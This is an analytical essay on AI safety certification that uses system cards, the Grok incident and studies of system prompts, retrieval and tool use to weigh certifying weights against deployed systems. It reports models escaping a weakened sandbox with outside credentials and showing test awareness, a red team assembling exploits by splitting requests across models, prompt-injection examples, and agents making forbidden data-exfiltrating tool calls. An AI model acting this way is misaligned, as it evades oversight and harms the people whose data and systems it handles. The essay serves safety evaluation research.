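# Certifying AI model weights or certifying the deployed AI system

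## What does a safety certificate for an AI cover, the weights or the running system?

A safety certificate for an AI is a statement, by a body that others have agreed to rely on, that the AI meets a stated standard of safety. It is less clear what such a statement covers for an AI than for an aircraft engine. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that almost nobody uses directly. People and governments use systems that a company or ministry has built around the file by adding instructions, documents, software tools and filters, and thousands of these systems can contain the same file at once. A certifier can vouch for the file or for a system that contains it. Laws on AI, including the European Union's AI Act, already separate the two, but the choice arises again when one state issues a certificate that another accepts.

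### One set of weights, two products

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic released a single set of weights as two products. Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the tests before release, more exactly describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reports. The same weights are used in a third product, Claude Security, which scans companies' code for flaws.

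Anthropic also did this in June, with an earlier pair introduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and on November 9, with the pair in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September release is therefore not unusual, and it is the best documented of the three for the present purpose.

Fable and Mythos differ only in the software around the weights. In Fable, a small detector reads the numbers inside the model as it runs and flags all traffic that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then decides whether to block that traffic. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the blocked requests instead. Similar filters cover biology. Mythos relaxes some of these filters for its vetted users.

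The effect is large. ExploitBench measures, in 16 steps, how far a model gets from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine towards a working attack. With all safeguards off, Anthropic recorded an average of 11.80 steps for Mythos 5.1. It published no score for Fable 5.1, because the filters fired on every cyber test, making Fable's results nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had completed 5.56 steps in June, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. The tests were a few months apart and the comparison is rough, but the same weights evidently underlie one product that scores about 12 and another that scores somewhere near 6.

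A smaller gap appears in ordinary technical work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 science and engineering tasks done through a command line, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Anthropic attributed the difference to cyber filters firing on tasks that involved no hacking. That is plausible, but each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is only about two standard errors of the difference, and chance may account for some of it.

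### What surrounds the weights

A language model works on text split into short pieces called tokens. Given some input, the computer multiplies and adds using the weights, in an order set by the model's architecture, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *w* is the weights and *x* is the input, the model is a function *f*(*w*, *x*) that returns a list of probabilities. Training sets *w*, and ordinary use doesn't change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes *w* and so produces a different function. Everything else a company adds affects *x*, what happens to the output, or how often the function runs.

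The bare model is the weights queried directly, with at most a standard instruction and no tools, documents or filters. If a firm used the bare model as an office assistant, an employee would type a request for a letter and the weights would produce one.

The firm first adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It might tell the model to keep to office matters and to be careful with staff in distress. Such instructions can considerably change how a model responds. Anthropic put harmful requests in seven languages to the Fable 5.1 weights, with the production filters off. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses gave no help towards the harm. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt, the share was 99.53%. With the same weights, undesirable responses fell from about one in 19 to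 about one in 200.

The next component is retrieval, software that fetches documents from a collection and places them in the model's input. The assistant can now quote the firm's contracts, but it also reads text written by outsiders. A supplier's invoice, for example, may contain an instruction to forward the payroll file, an attack known as prompt injection.

So far, the worst the assistant can produce is bad text. That changes when the firm adds tools, which are programs the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format, and permissions, which determine what those programs will do on its behalf. The assistant can first send mail, then edit calendars, then run commands on the office network. Small details of a tool matter a lot. For one test, Anthropic gave its models a tool that could fetch web pages only from addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In earlier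 internal testing, the company had found that a model with a tool that accepted any address could run its own code on outside web services, beyond the test environment. No one could have told from the product's name or its weights which version of the tool was in place.

A scaffold is software that turns the assistant into an agent by calling the model repeatedly, splitting up tasks, passing on results and running the tools. An employee can then ask in the evening for every mailbox to be moved to a new server and find the job done in the morning. Even a crude scaffold has some effect. In one arm of the ExploitBench test, the scaffold only sent a message to keep trying whenever the model stopped early, and the average for Mythos 5.1 rose from 11.80 steps to 12.61. More elaborate scaffolds run several copies of the model side by side. In Anthropic's tests on rebuilding computer programs, a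 team of five agents reached a given middling score in half the time a single agent needed.

The deployed system also includes safeguards, meaning protections outside the weights such as filters on input and output, monitoring, and access controls. The firm might, for example, require a human to approve any command that deletes data. Companies often use the word more widely to include a model's trained habit of refusing certain requests, but that habit is part of the weights, so anyone who copies them gets the habit without the filters. Safeguards can also bring other weights into the system, as when Fable hands a conversation to Opus 4.8. In a behavioural audit of the full system, Anthropic found that these handovers made conduct slightly worse on several measures because Opus 4.8 was less well aligned, though it was also less capable of doing damage.

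The last item is the computing budget, which is how much calculation the operator lets the model do on a task. Fable 5.1 solved 68.0% of the programming tasks in CursorBench, a benchmark run by the maker of a code editor, at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum effort. But on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, its score peaked at medium effort, because at higher settings it more often made small changes in files that the task had not mentioned, which the graders count as failure. If an office agent with network access makes more unrequested changes as its budget grows, that affects safety as much as quality.

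The deployed system is the weights plus everything else that runs with them in use. A configuration is one particular choice of weights, system prompt, tools, permissions, documents, safeguards, scaffold and computing budget. The firm in the example has used at least seven configurations, all with the same weights *w*.

### The four parts of a certificate

Issuers of a certificate have to settle, openly or by default, what they are certifying, what they claim about it, the conditions under which the claim holds, and which changes end the certificate.

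The unit of certification is the thing a certificate names, and a product name is too ambiguous to identify it. Within a single system card, "Mythos 5.1" refers to the model with no safeguards in the cyber tests, the model without a system prompt in the tests on harmful requests, and the model with every filter except the cyber ones in the audit of the full system. Anthropic explains each usage where it occurs, but a certificate that named only "Mythos 5.1" would leave unclear which of these its issuer had examined. The name "Fable" is also ambiguous. In most of Anthropic's own applications, the handover to a weaker model is automatic, but *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's product page for the November version, says that customers who build on the programming interface must set it up themselves.

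The claim can concern capability, propensity or safeguards, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A model's capability is the most it can do, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They may write better prompts, give the model more time, or use a special version without the trained refusals. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off produced a full working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts, starting from known crashes and without some of the browser's normal defences. A safety certificate would usually need the opposite kind of claim, that a model cannot do something. For example, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the same model cannot functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. Such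 negative claims are harder to support because a single success refutes them, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not try the right thing.

Propensity is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened enclosure, most of them solvable only by getting out. Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside the enclosure in 21% of the scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. These rates would be different with another set of scenarios. Anthropic also concedes that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the 5.2 models' output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes their behavior in real use harder to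 predict.

A claim about safeguards concerns how well the protections work. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits from Fable 5.1, and obtained no complete one from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce a working exploit by asking Fable for innocent-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model for the dangerous steps. Anthropic considers this minor because it expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, and it may well be right. The reports "writes a Firefox exploit 98% of the time" and "yielded no complete exploit in 74 hours of attack" are both fair and do not conflict, because they describe different products built from the same weights file.

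The conditions define where the claim is supposed to hold. In traditional safety engineering they are explicit. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a defined operating environment". It gives the example of a humanoid robot, which poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory. For an AI, the conditions include both these surroundings and the set *C* of configurations for which the certificate is meant to hold. The certifier asserts that some property *P* is true of every configuration *c* in *C*. If the certificate names a running system, *C* may have a single member, such as the office agent exactly as installed in March, or it may be a family, such as all office agents built on these weights that can read the network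 but not alter it. If the certificate names only the weights *w* and adds no conditions, *C* contains every system that anyone could build from *w*, including those nobody has thought of yet. People disagree about how many interesting properties hold over a set that large. *AI safety is not a model property*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that, with a few exceptions, safety questions have no answer at the level of the model alone.

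Fine-tuning is the obvious change that could end a certificate for the weights, but many changes could end a certificate for the running system, and they happen often. Shortly before the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic added language to the claude.ai system prompt because reviewers had seen the model describe self-harm as something that brings relief. After launching the earlier Fable 5, it revised that product's biology filters to block fewer harmless requests. Both changes look like improvements, and both altered the running system without requiring new weights. If every such edit ended the certificate, the certifier would have to re-test constantly. Letting small edits pass would require a rule for what counts as small and someone able to notice when an operator breaks it.

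### Why the question is harder between states

Within a single country, a regulator can demand the system prompt and the list of permissions, send inspectors, impose fines, and go to court if the operator lied. These powers don't remove the technical difficulty of verifying the configuration, but they make the operator's promises about it enforceable.

Suppose state A issues the certificate and a ministry in state B runs the office agent. If the ministry holds its own copy of the weights, it controls every other part of the system. A's testers may have examined the agent with a filter on its commands and no permission to alter accounts, but the ministry can remove the filter and grant the permission in an afternoon. A may have no reason to trust B's assurance that this hasn't happened, especially if they are rivals. A also can't easily check, because governments keep information like a ministry's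 instructions, documents and network permissions from each other. If the agent does military or intelligence work, A may never learn that it exists. If A does discover a breach, the operator answers to B's courts, which may have no law to apply or may be unwilling to apply one against their own government.

B may also distrust A. If the weights stay on a company's servers in A and the ministry only sends requests to them, the company controls the model's filters and fallbacks, and B, like any outsider, cannot always tell whether it is getting the configuration that A certified. At its release in June, Fable 5 contained an intervention that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier AI, and according to iTnews it did so without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this practice, but a government that wanted to serve a foreign customer something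 other than what it had certified would presumably not disclose it.

So across a border, any claim that depends on the configuration relies on the word of whoever controls it. A claim about the weights avoids this only if it stays true whatever the other side builds around them. Whether many useful claims meet that condition depends on how much an AI's behaviour shifts when the weights stay fixed and one part around them changes.

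## How far does behaviour change when only the system prompt or the retrieved documents change?

The system prompt and the retrieved documents are the easiest parts of a deployed system to change. An operator can edit the prompt or connect a new folder of documents in minutes without changing the weights the certifier examined.

Changing the system prompt or the retrieved documents affects a model's answer in the same way as rewording the question, because all three are part of the same input. The model computes *f*(*w*, *x*), where *w* is the weights and *x* is a single string of tokens, usually the system prompt followed by the documents, the conversation so far and the latest question. Markers in the string show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but those markers are tokens too. In training, the model learns to follow the system prompt over a user's wishes and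 to treat a quoted document as material to work on, but nothing in the arithmetic enforces these learned tendencies. Any token in *x* can shift the probabilities of the next one, and only experiments can show how large the shift is.

### Instructions that make a model safer

AI companies rely on system prompts to change how their models behave. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, put much of Grok 4's protection in the system prompt. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the prompt includes instructions to be honest and to decline requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm, along with a warning about jailbreaks (messages written to get round a model's refusals). In the versions on sale, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful queries, and about 1% when testers hid a jailbreak in the system message. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok Code Fast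 1 Model Card* (2025) report the same benefit from the refusal policy in those models.

xAI published no figures for Grok 4 without the prompt, so the size of the improvement rests on the company's word. The instructions also have limits. Even with the one on honesty, Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions in MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. And anyone running the same weights under a prompt of their own would go without all of these instructions.

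xAI makes a further claim, that the policy lets Grok 4 refuse more precisely, turning down only requests with clear harmful intent. That is a stronger claim than that the model refuses more often, and refusal rates on harmful queries can't support it.

### Refusing more and judging better

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate discriminability from response bias. Suppose the model gives each request a score for how harmful it looks, and refuses any request that scores above some threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The model's discriminability, *d*′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Its response bias, or criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily.

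Nobody has to see the scores to estimate these quantities. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose a model refuses 84 of 100 harmful requests and 16 of 100 harmless ones. *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) about −1, so *d*′ is 2 and *c* is 0. The operator then adds a sentence telling the model to put safety first, and the model refuses 93 of the harmful requests and 31 of the harmless ones. The values of *z* are now about 1.5 and −0.5, so *c* has fallen to −0.5 but *d*′ is still 2. The model has become more cautious without getting any better at telling the requests apart. If the sentence had improved the model's judgment, it might have refused 93 harmful requests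 and only 7 harmless ones, for a *d*′ of about 3. A tester who tried only harmful requests would record 93 refusals in both cases. Likewise, the drop in harmful responses that Anthropic measured with the claude.ai system prompt doesn't by itself show which kind of change took place.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measures response bias and discriminability in 13 models, with 72 different system prompts and with none. The prompts fall into eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification, or ignoring instructions inside quoted text. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. In the refusing family, a vague prompt reads "Be safety-first when responding", explicit prompts spell out when to refuse, and the third level adds what to do in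 doubtful cases.

The requests came from three existing benchmarks. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look dangerous, and IHEval tests how a model handles conflicting instructions. For the signal detection analysis, each of the study's ten open-weight models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest. The requests stayed fixed while the system prompts varied.

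The prompts mostly moved the threshold for refusing. The average *c* was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.36, close to the study's average, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, with *c* falling from 0.506 to 0.435 and then 0.363 across the three levels of clarity, while *d*′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The prompt family had a small but odd effect on *d*′. Prompts that put answering first gave the best discrimination (2.46), and those that told the model to rely on evidence gave the worst (2.25).

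Prompts also affected how often models asked for clarification or refused. Under prompts that asked models to seek clarification, 47.4% of responses sought more information, against 32.3% under the other prompt families. Prompts that put refusing first increased refusals from 15.5% to 20.8% of all responses. Under both kinds of prompt, however, models did something other than what the prompt favoured in most responses.

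Once the other factors are set aside, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in discriminability (how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests) and 94% of that in the criterion. The prompt family accounted for 8% and 29%, respectively. This moderately supports certifying weights, since discriminability looks largely like a property of the weights. However, the models ranged from one with four billion weights to the leading commercial systems, and such a wide range makes the model's share look large.

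The prompts were also all benign. Even those that favour answering include no instruction to drop restraint, and several include a reminder to refuse clearly harmful requests. A hostile operator could write far worse prompts, and some fine-tuned models misbehave only under particular prompts that a sample of ordinary instructions would probably miss.

The evidence on current models is thin. Gupta and Tanwisuth included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because of the cost they based each of these models' refusal scores on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. They also set these models to low reasoning effort. xAI may still be right that explicit reasoning about the refusal policy makes Grok more precise, because an experiment with little reasoning might not show that benefit.

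The labels are also unreliable. A small language model sorted the responses into types, and one human who checked 105 of them agreed with the final labels on 68.6%. Most of the disagreements were over replies that decline the dangerous part of a request and offer a safe alternative. The labels matched the human's on only 5 of 27 such replies. The analysis counts these replies as non-refusals, so a prompt that led a model to offer safe alternatives instead of refusing outright would appear to make it less strict.

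### The Grok episode of July 2025

These experiments used short prompts and single replies. An accident involving a real system prompt suggests that the effect can be much larger in deployed systems. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, including one that praised Adolf Hitler. CBS News identified the model as Grok 3, the version before Grok 4.

xAI later published an explanation, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. The company traced the posts to an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and called this "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the timing from the same thread: the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, ran for 16 hours, and brought back a set of instructions that xAI had meant to retire.

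Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of the instructions Grok was given: that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. None of these was an instruction to post antisemitic content. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, so when users posted extremist material, Grok posted similar material in reply. A reviewer who read the instructions before launch might have found them crude but still approved them, because the harm depended on what users would post and how these particular weights would respond.

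By xAI's account, the episode is a natural experiment in which the weights stayed fixed, the instructions changed, and the behaviour became much worse within a day. However, in its first statement, on July 9, the company promised to "update the model where training could be improved", which suggests that it was then looking at the weights as well. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI had made an earlier change to Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". She thinks that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably also played a part.

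Grok's recovery doesn't isolate the cause any better, because xAI paused its replies, began blocking hate speech before it appeared, rewrote the surrounding software and released Grok 4, all within days. No one published a test of the old weights with only the bad instructions removed. xAI's explanation is still the best fit for how suddenly the behaviour started. It is also compatible with Czopek's point, since a prompt can only draw out what training has put into the weights. However, outsiders had only xAI's word that the weights had not changed.

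According to xAI, a software update had restored these instructions to Grok's prompt without anyone deciding to use them. A certifier who had approved the prompt xAI intended to use would therefore not have approved the one that was running.

### Safe documents, unsafe answers

Retrieved text soon caused bad behaviour as well. According to xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found a meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Elon Musk or xAI had said. xAI tried to correct this by changing the system prompt to tell the model to answer from its own independent analysis.

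An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models are safer when they answer from a trusted collection of documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) than when they answer from memory. They put 5,592 harmful questions to each of eleven models released in 2023 and 2024, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another language model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if two judge models agreed that at least one paragraph in it was. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe by this standard.

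The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
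| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

The most striking case is Llama 3 8B, which gave an unsafe answer to about one question in 300 without documents. With documents, it did so for about one in 11 (9.2%), and 82% of those unsafe answers came with documents that the judges had passed as safe. The model failed in seven of the study's 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

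Some of the categories are less serious, such as legal practice without a licence and tailored financial advice. An and colleagues accept that answering a legal question may be proper when the document collection consists of statutes. The rates are therefore a better measure of how much a model's refusals weaken than of danger.

An and colleagues looked for the cause in three places, starting with the model itself. Models ranked in roughly the same order of safety with documents as without. With documents, a model still gave unsafe answers to many of the questions it had answered unsafely without them, and also to some it had previously answered safely. The obvious exception in the ranking was Gemma, whose record barely changed.

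Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were too rare to explain the overall rise. In a sample of unsafe answers based on safe documents, the researchers found that models had misused harmless information. One turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the model added harmful details from its training, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents. Even a single document could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it less safe.

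The last possible explanation was skill at using documents, and it explains why Gemma had looked safe: it was bad at answering from retrieved text. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, Gemma was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time, often because it wrongly concluded that the answer wasn't there. Most of the other models were right about two-thirds of the time or more and rarely refused.

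An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents, so models have not learned to refuse requests to summarise sources. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Another of their results suggests that testing a model without documents can understate its safety with them as well as overstate it. They used two automatic methods to find strings of text that break the refusals of Llama 3 8B without retrieval. Most of these attacks failed once the researchers added documents. A red team that tested only the model without documents would therefore have missed ordinary questions that get past its refusals when documents are present, and would have collected attacks that mostly fail in that setting.

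### Which documents do the damage

A weakness of this study is that the retriever chose the documents, so their content varied from question to question. An encyclopedia article on an explosive may answer a dangerous question without looking harmful to a judge model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, therefore chose the documents themselves. They collected 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer and asked each one under four conditions: without documents, with a document that contains the answer, with documents on the same topic that don't contain it, and with documents on unrelated, harmless subjects such as birds. They tested five fairly small open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025.

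The next table shows how often, in percent, a model's response conveyed the specific harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

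Retrieved documents reduce a model's safety by far the most when they contain the answer. This confirms that refusals by the bare model don't carry over to a system with retrieval. However, a model that repeats a paragraph of Wikipedia adds little to what a determined reader could find anyway. Every model was safer with unrelated documents than with none, so a longer input is not dangerous in itself.

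In the middle case, the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three judge models rate the responses for harm. With these documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses at about their normal rates or below. Phi was slightly worse than normal but still very safe, and only Qwen became clearly more harmful. Qwen refused one question about a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given documents on the topic, it noted that they didn't contain the information and then answered from its own knowledge. This supports An and colleagues' argument that safe documents can lead a model to reveal harmful knowledge stored in its weights, but the effect was clear in only one of the five models. I would guess that some of An's "safe" paragraphs contained usable answers, which would explain part of the difference.

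The new benchmark may in turn understate the problem. Its questions come from particular Wikipedia articles and often concern obscure details, such as the filling of an old type of bomb. A small model may not have learned the answer, in which case it won't produce it however many related documents it is given, but larger models have learned more.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also distinguish two kinds of refusal that a simple count would merge. Without documents, Phi declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. Given articles about gardening, it declined because they didn't contain the answer. Most tests would count the second reply as safe, but it doesn't show what the model would do if given a document that did contain the answer. When a document held the answer, models that used documents well were somewhat safer, contrary to what the researchers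 had expected, but a correlation across five models could easily be chance.

The measured rate of unsafe responses also depends on the judge. Averaged over all models and conditions, one judge flagged 14% of responses as unsafe, another 17% and the third 20%. On questions about cyberattacks, two of them flagged 24% and 22%, and the other only 4%. The overall trends were similar across judges, but a certificate that set a maximum rate of unsafe answers would also have to name the judge.

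Both retrieval studies bear on whether testing models without documents predicts how they rank on safety with documents. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. In the later study, this held for Phi and Llama, the two safest in both settings. It failed for Qwen, which was third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe with documents on the topic, whether or not they contained the answer. A buyer who chose Qwen over Gemma or Ministral because of the results without documents would have got a less safe model for an assistant that reads such documents.

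Neither study covers the leading models of 2026. The most robust model An and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them such questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Their benchmark is public, so a certifier with a developer's permission could run it on a current model.

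## Do refusals shown in chat hold when the model can use tools?

A retrieved document changes what a model writes, but someone still has to read the text and act on it, whereas a model with tools can take the action itself.

The software around the model lists the available tools in the model's input. The model can reply in ordinary language or write a call, which is a formatted request that runs one of the tools. The software then adds the result to the input, and the model continues. In chat, a refusal is a sentence such as "I can't help with that". With tools, safety depends on whether the model writes the call, and a single reply can contain both a refusal and a call.

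Agents also carry out tasks over many steps. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) describe an agent's work as a loop of up to eight stages, including planning, choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result. The agent may repeat the loop many times, so a request that is plainly harmful as a whole can become a series of steps that each look routine.

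The harm a mistake can do then depends on the system's permissions. The survey ranks systems from Level 0, which only make recommendations, to Level 3, which plan and carry out whole tasks with little or no human approval. A Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves each action. If the office agent wrongly tries to send the payroll file to a supplier, a person can stop it at Level 1, but at Level 3 it will already have sent the file.

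### Early tests of agents

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, such as finding a forger online and ordering a false passport. Each task required two to eight simulated tools. When the researchers made the requests without disguising them, Llama 3.1 405B refused 88.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%, but GPT-4o refused only 48.9%, GPT-4o mini 22% and Mistral Large 2 1.1%. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6% and Mistral Large 2's to 32.7%.

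Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that current safety training may not fully carry over to agents. These rates alone can't establish that, because a model that rarely refuses as an agent may also rarely refuse in chat. BrowserART, a test from the same year by Kumar and colleagues, compared the two settings. In a web browser, an agent built on GPT-4o pursued harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that people had rewritten the prompts for that result, so the prompts changed as well as the setting.

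### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put each harmful request to a model in three ways: in plain chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and wording that put more pressure on the model to comply. They call each set of three a matched triple. One request was to pull a student's full academic history and send it to a personal email address, bypassing the normal access procedure. The requests covered four fields (finance, healthcare, education and law), four styles of phrasing, three system prompts and two wordings, with four separately written versions of each combination. This gave 384 harmful triples per model, and the researchers wrote as many harmless ones.

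Each field had five tools, such as one that retrieves patient records and one that changes grades. A fixed rule for each tool checked every call for a forbidden action, such as requesting protected health information or leaving a required approval blank. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools, depending on the model. The software recorded the calls without carrying them out, and the agent had no planning module or memory.

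The main measure covers only requests that the model refused in chat. If *R* is the set of triples in which it refused in chat, and *U* is the set in which it made a forbidden call with tools, then the conditioned divergence is

*D* = |*R* ∩ *U*| / |*R*|.

Qwen3-14B's published rates correspond to 289 refusals in chat out of 384 requests, or 75%. With tools and ordinary wording, the model made a forbidden call on 150 of those 289, so *D* is 150/289, or 52%. *D* excludes the other 95 requests, so a model can't get a bad score merely because it seldom refuses in chat.

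The table gives the results in percent. The last three columns break down the results for ordinary wording by system prompt: a neutral one, one with safety reminders, and one that encourages tool use.

| Model | Refused in chat | *D*, ordinary wording | *D*, under pressure | *D*, neutral prompt | *D*, safety prompt | *D*, tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 52 | 66 | 63 | 39 | 58 |
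| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 23 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 11 | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 18 |

All five models made forbidden tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. Refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to which model was safest with tools. Qwen and Command R refused at fairly similar rates, but Qwen's divergence between chat and tool use was five times Command R's. The overall figures have a margin of error of up to nine points either way, too small to explain that difference. Pressure made the problem worse in only two models.

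Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the divergence in every model, but by very different amounts. Gemma's fell from 25% to 3%, which an operator might accept, while Qwen's was still 39%. As with Grok 4's instructions, this protection disappears when an operator changes the prompt.

The published rates also show that each model made forbidden calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on those it had not. Qwen made a forbidden call on 52% of the requests it had refused and 62% of the others. The figures are 23% and 48% for Llama, 29% and 41% for Mistral, 13% and 24% for Gemma, and 10% and 14% for Command R. A refusal in chat is therefore some evidence of what the same model will do with tools, but the rate of forbidden calls was lower by about half at best, and by only a sixth for Qwen.

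Command R did well largely because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. On harmless requests it called a tool 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. An operator who found it too passive might well add a line to the prompt encouraging it to use its tools. With a prompt that did this, its divergence was 18%, compared with 8% with the neutral prompt.

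Llama's figures are the least reliable. The model made forbidden calls on 29% of the harmful requests in the main experiment, but on between 45% and 61% in the baselines of three later experiments in the same paper.

### What changed besides the tools

Only the tool versions of the requests mention tools, and they name the one to use, so the experiment changed the wording as well as the setting. In their discussion, Gupta and colleagues call the failure intrinsic to the tool setting, but elsewhere they correctly concede that their design can't separate the two causes. This confound matters less to a certifier than to a scientist, because people who give a model tools will also word their requests differently.

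A model may also decline a request in chat because it lacks the means to fulfill it, just as Phi declined a question when its documents lacked the answer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes this from refusing a harmful request. A model without access to student records may decline to provide a student's history simply because it can't get it, and a tool removes that reason. Gupta and colleagues count any reply that declines as a refusal. In their example, Gemma cited ethics and the law, but Llama replied only "I can't fulfill that request", which could mean either. Some of the measured divergence may therefore come from models that declined only because they lacked access. That would be less alarming as a finding about safety training, but it would make refusal rates in chat even less useful as evidence about agents.

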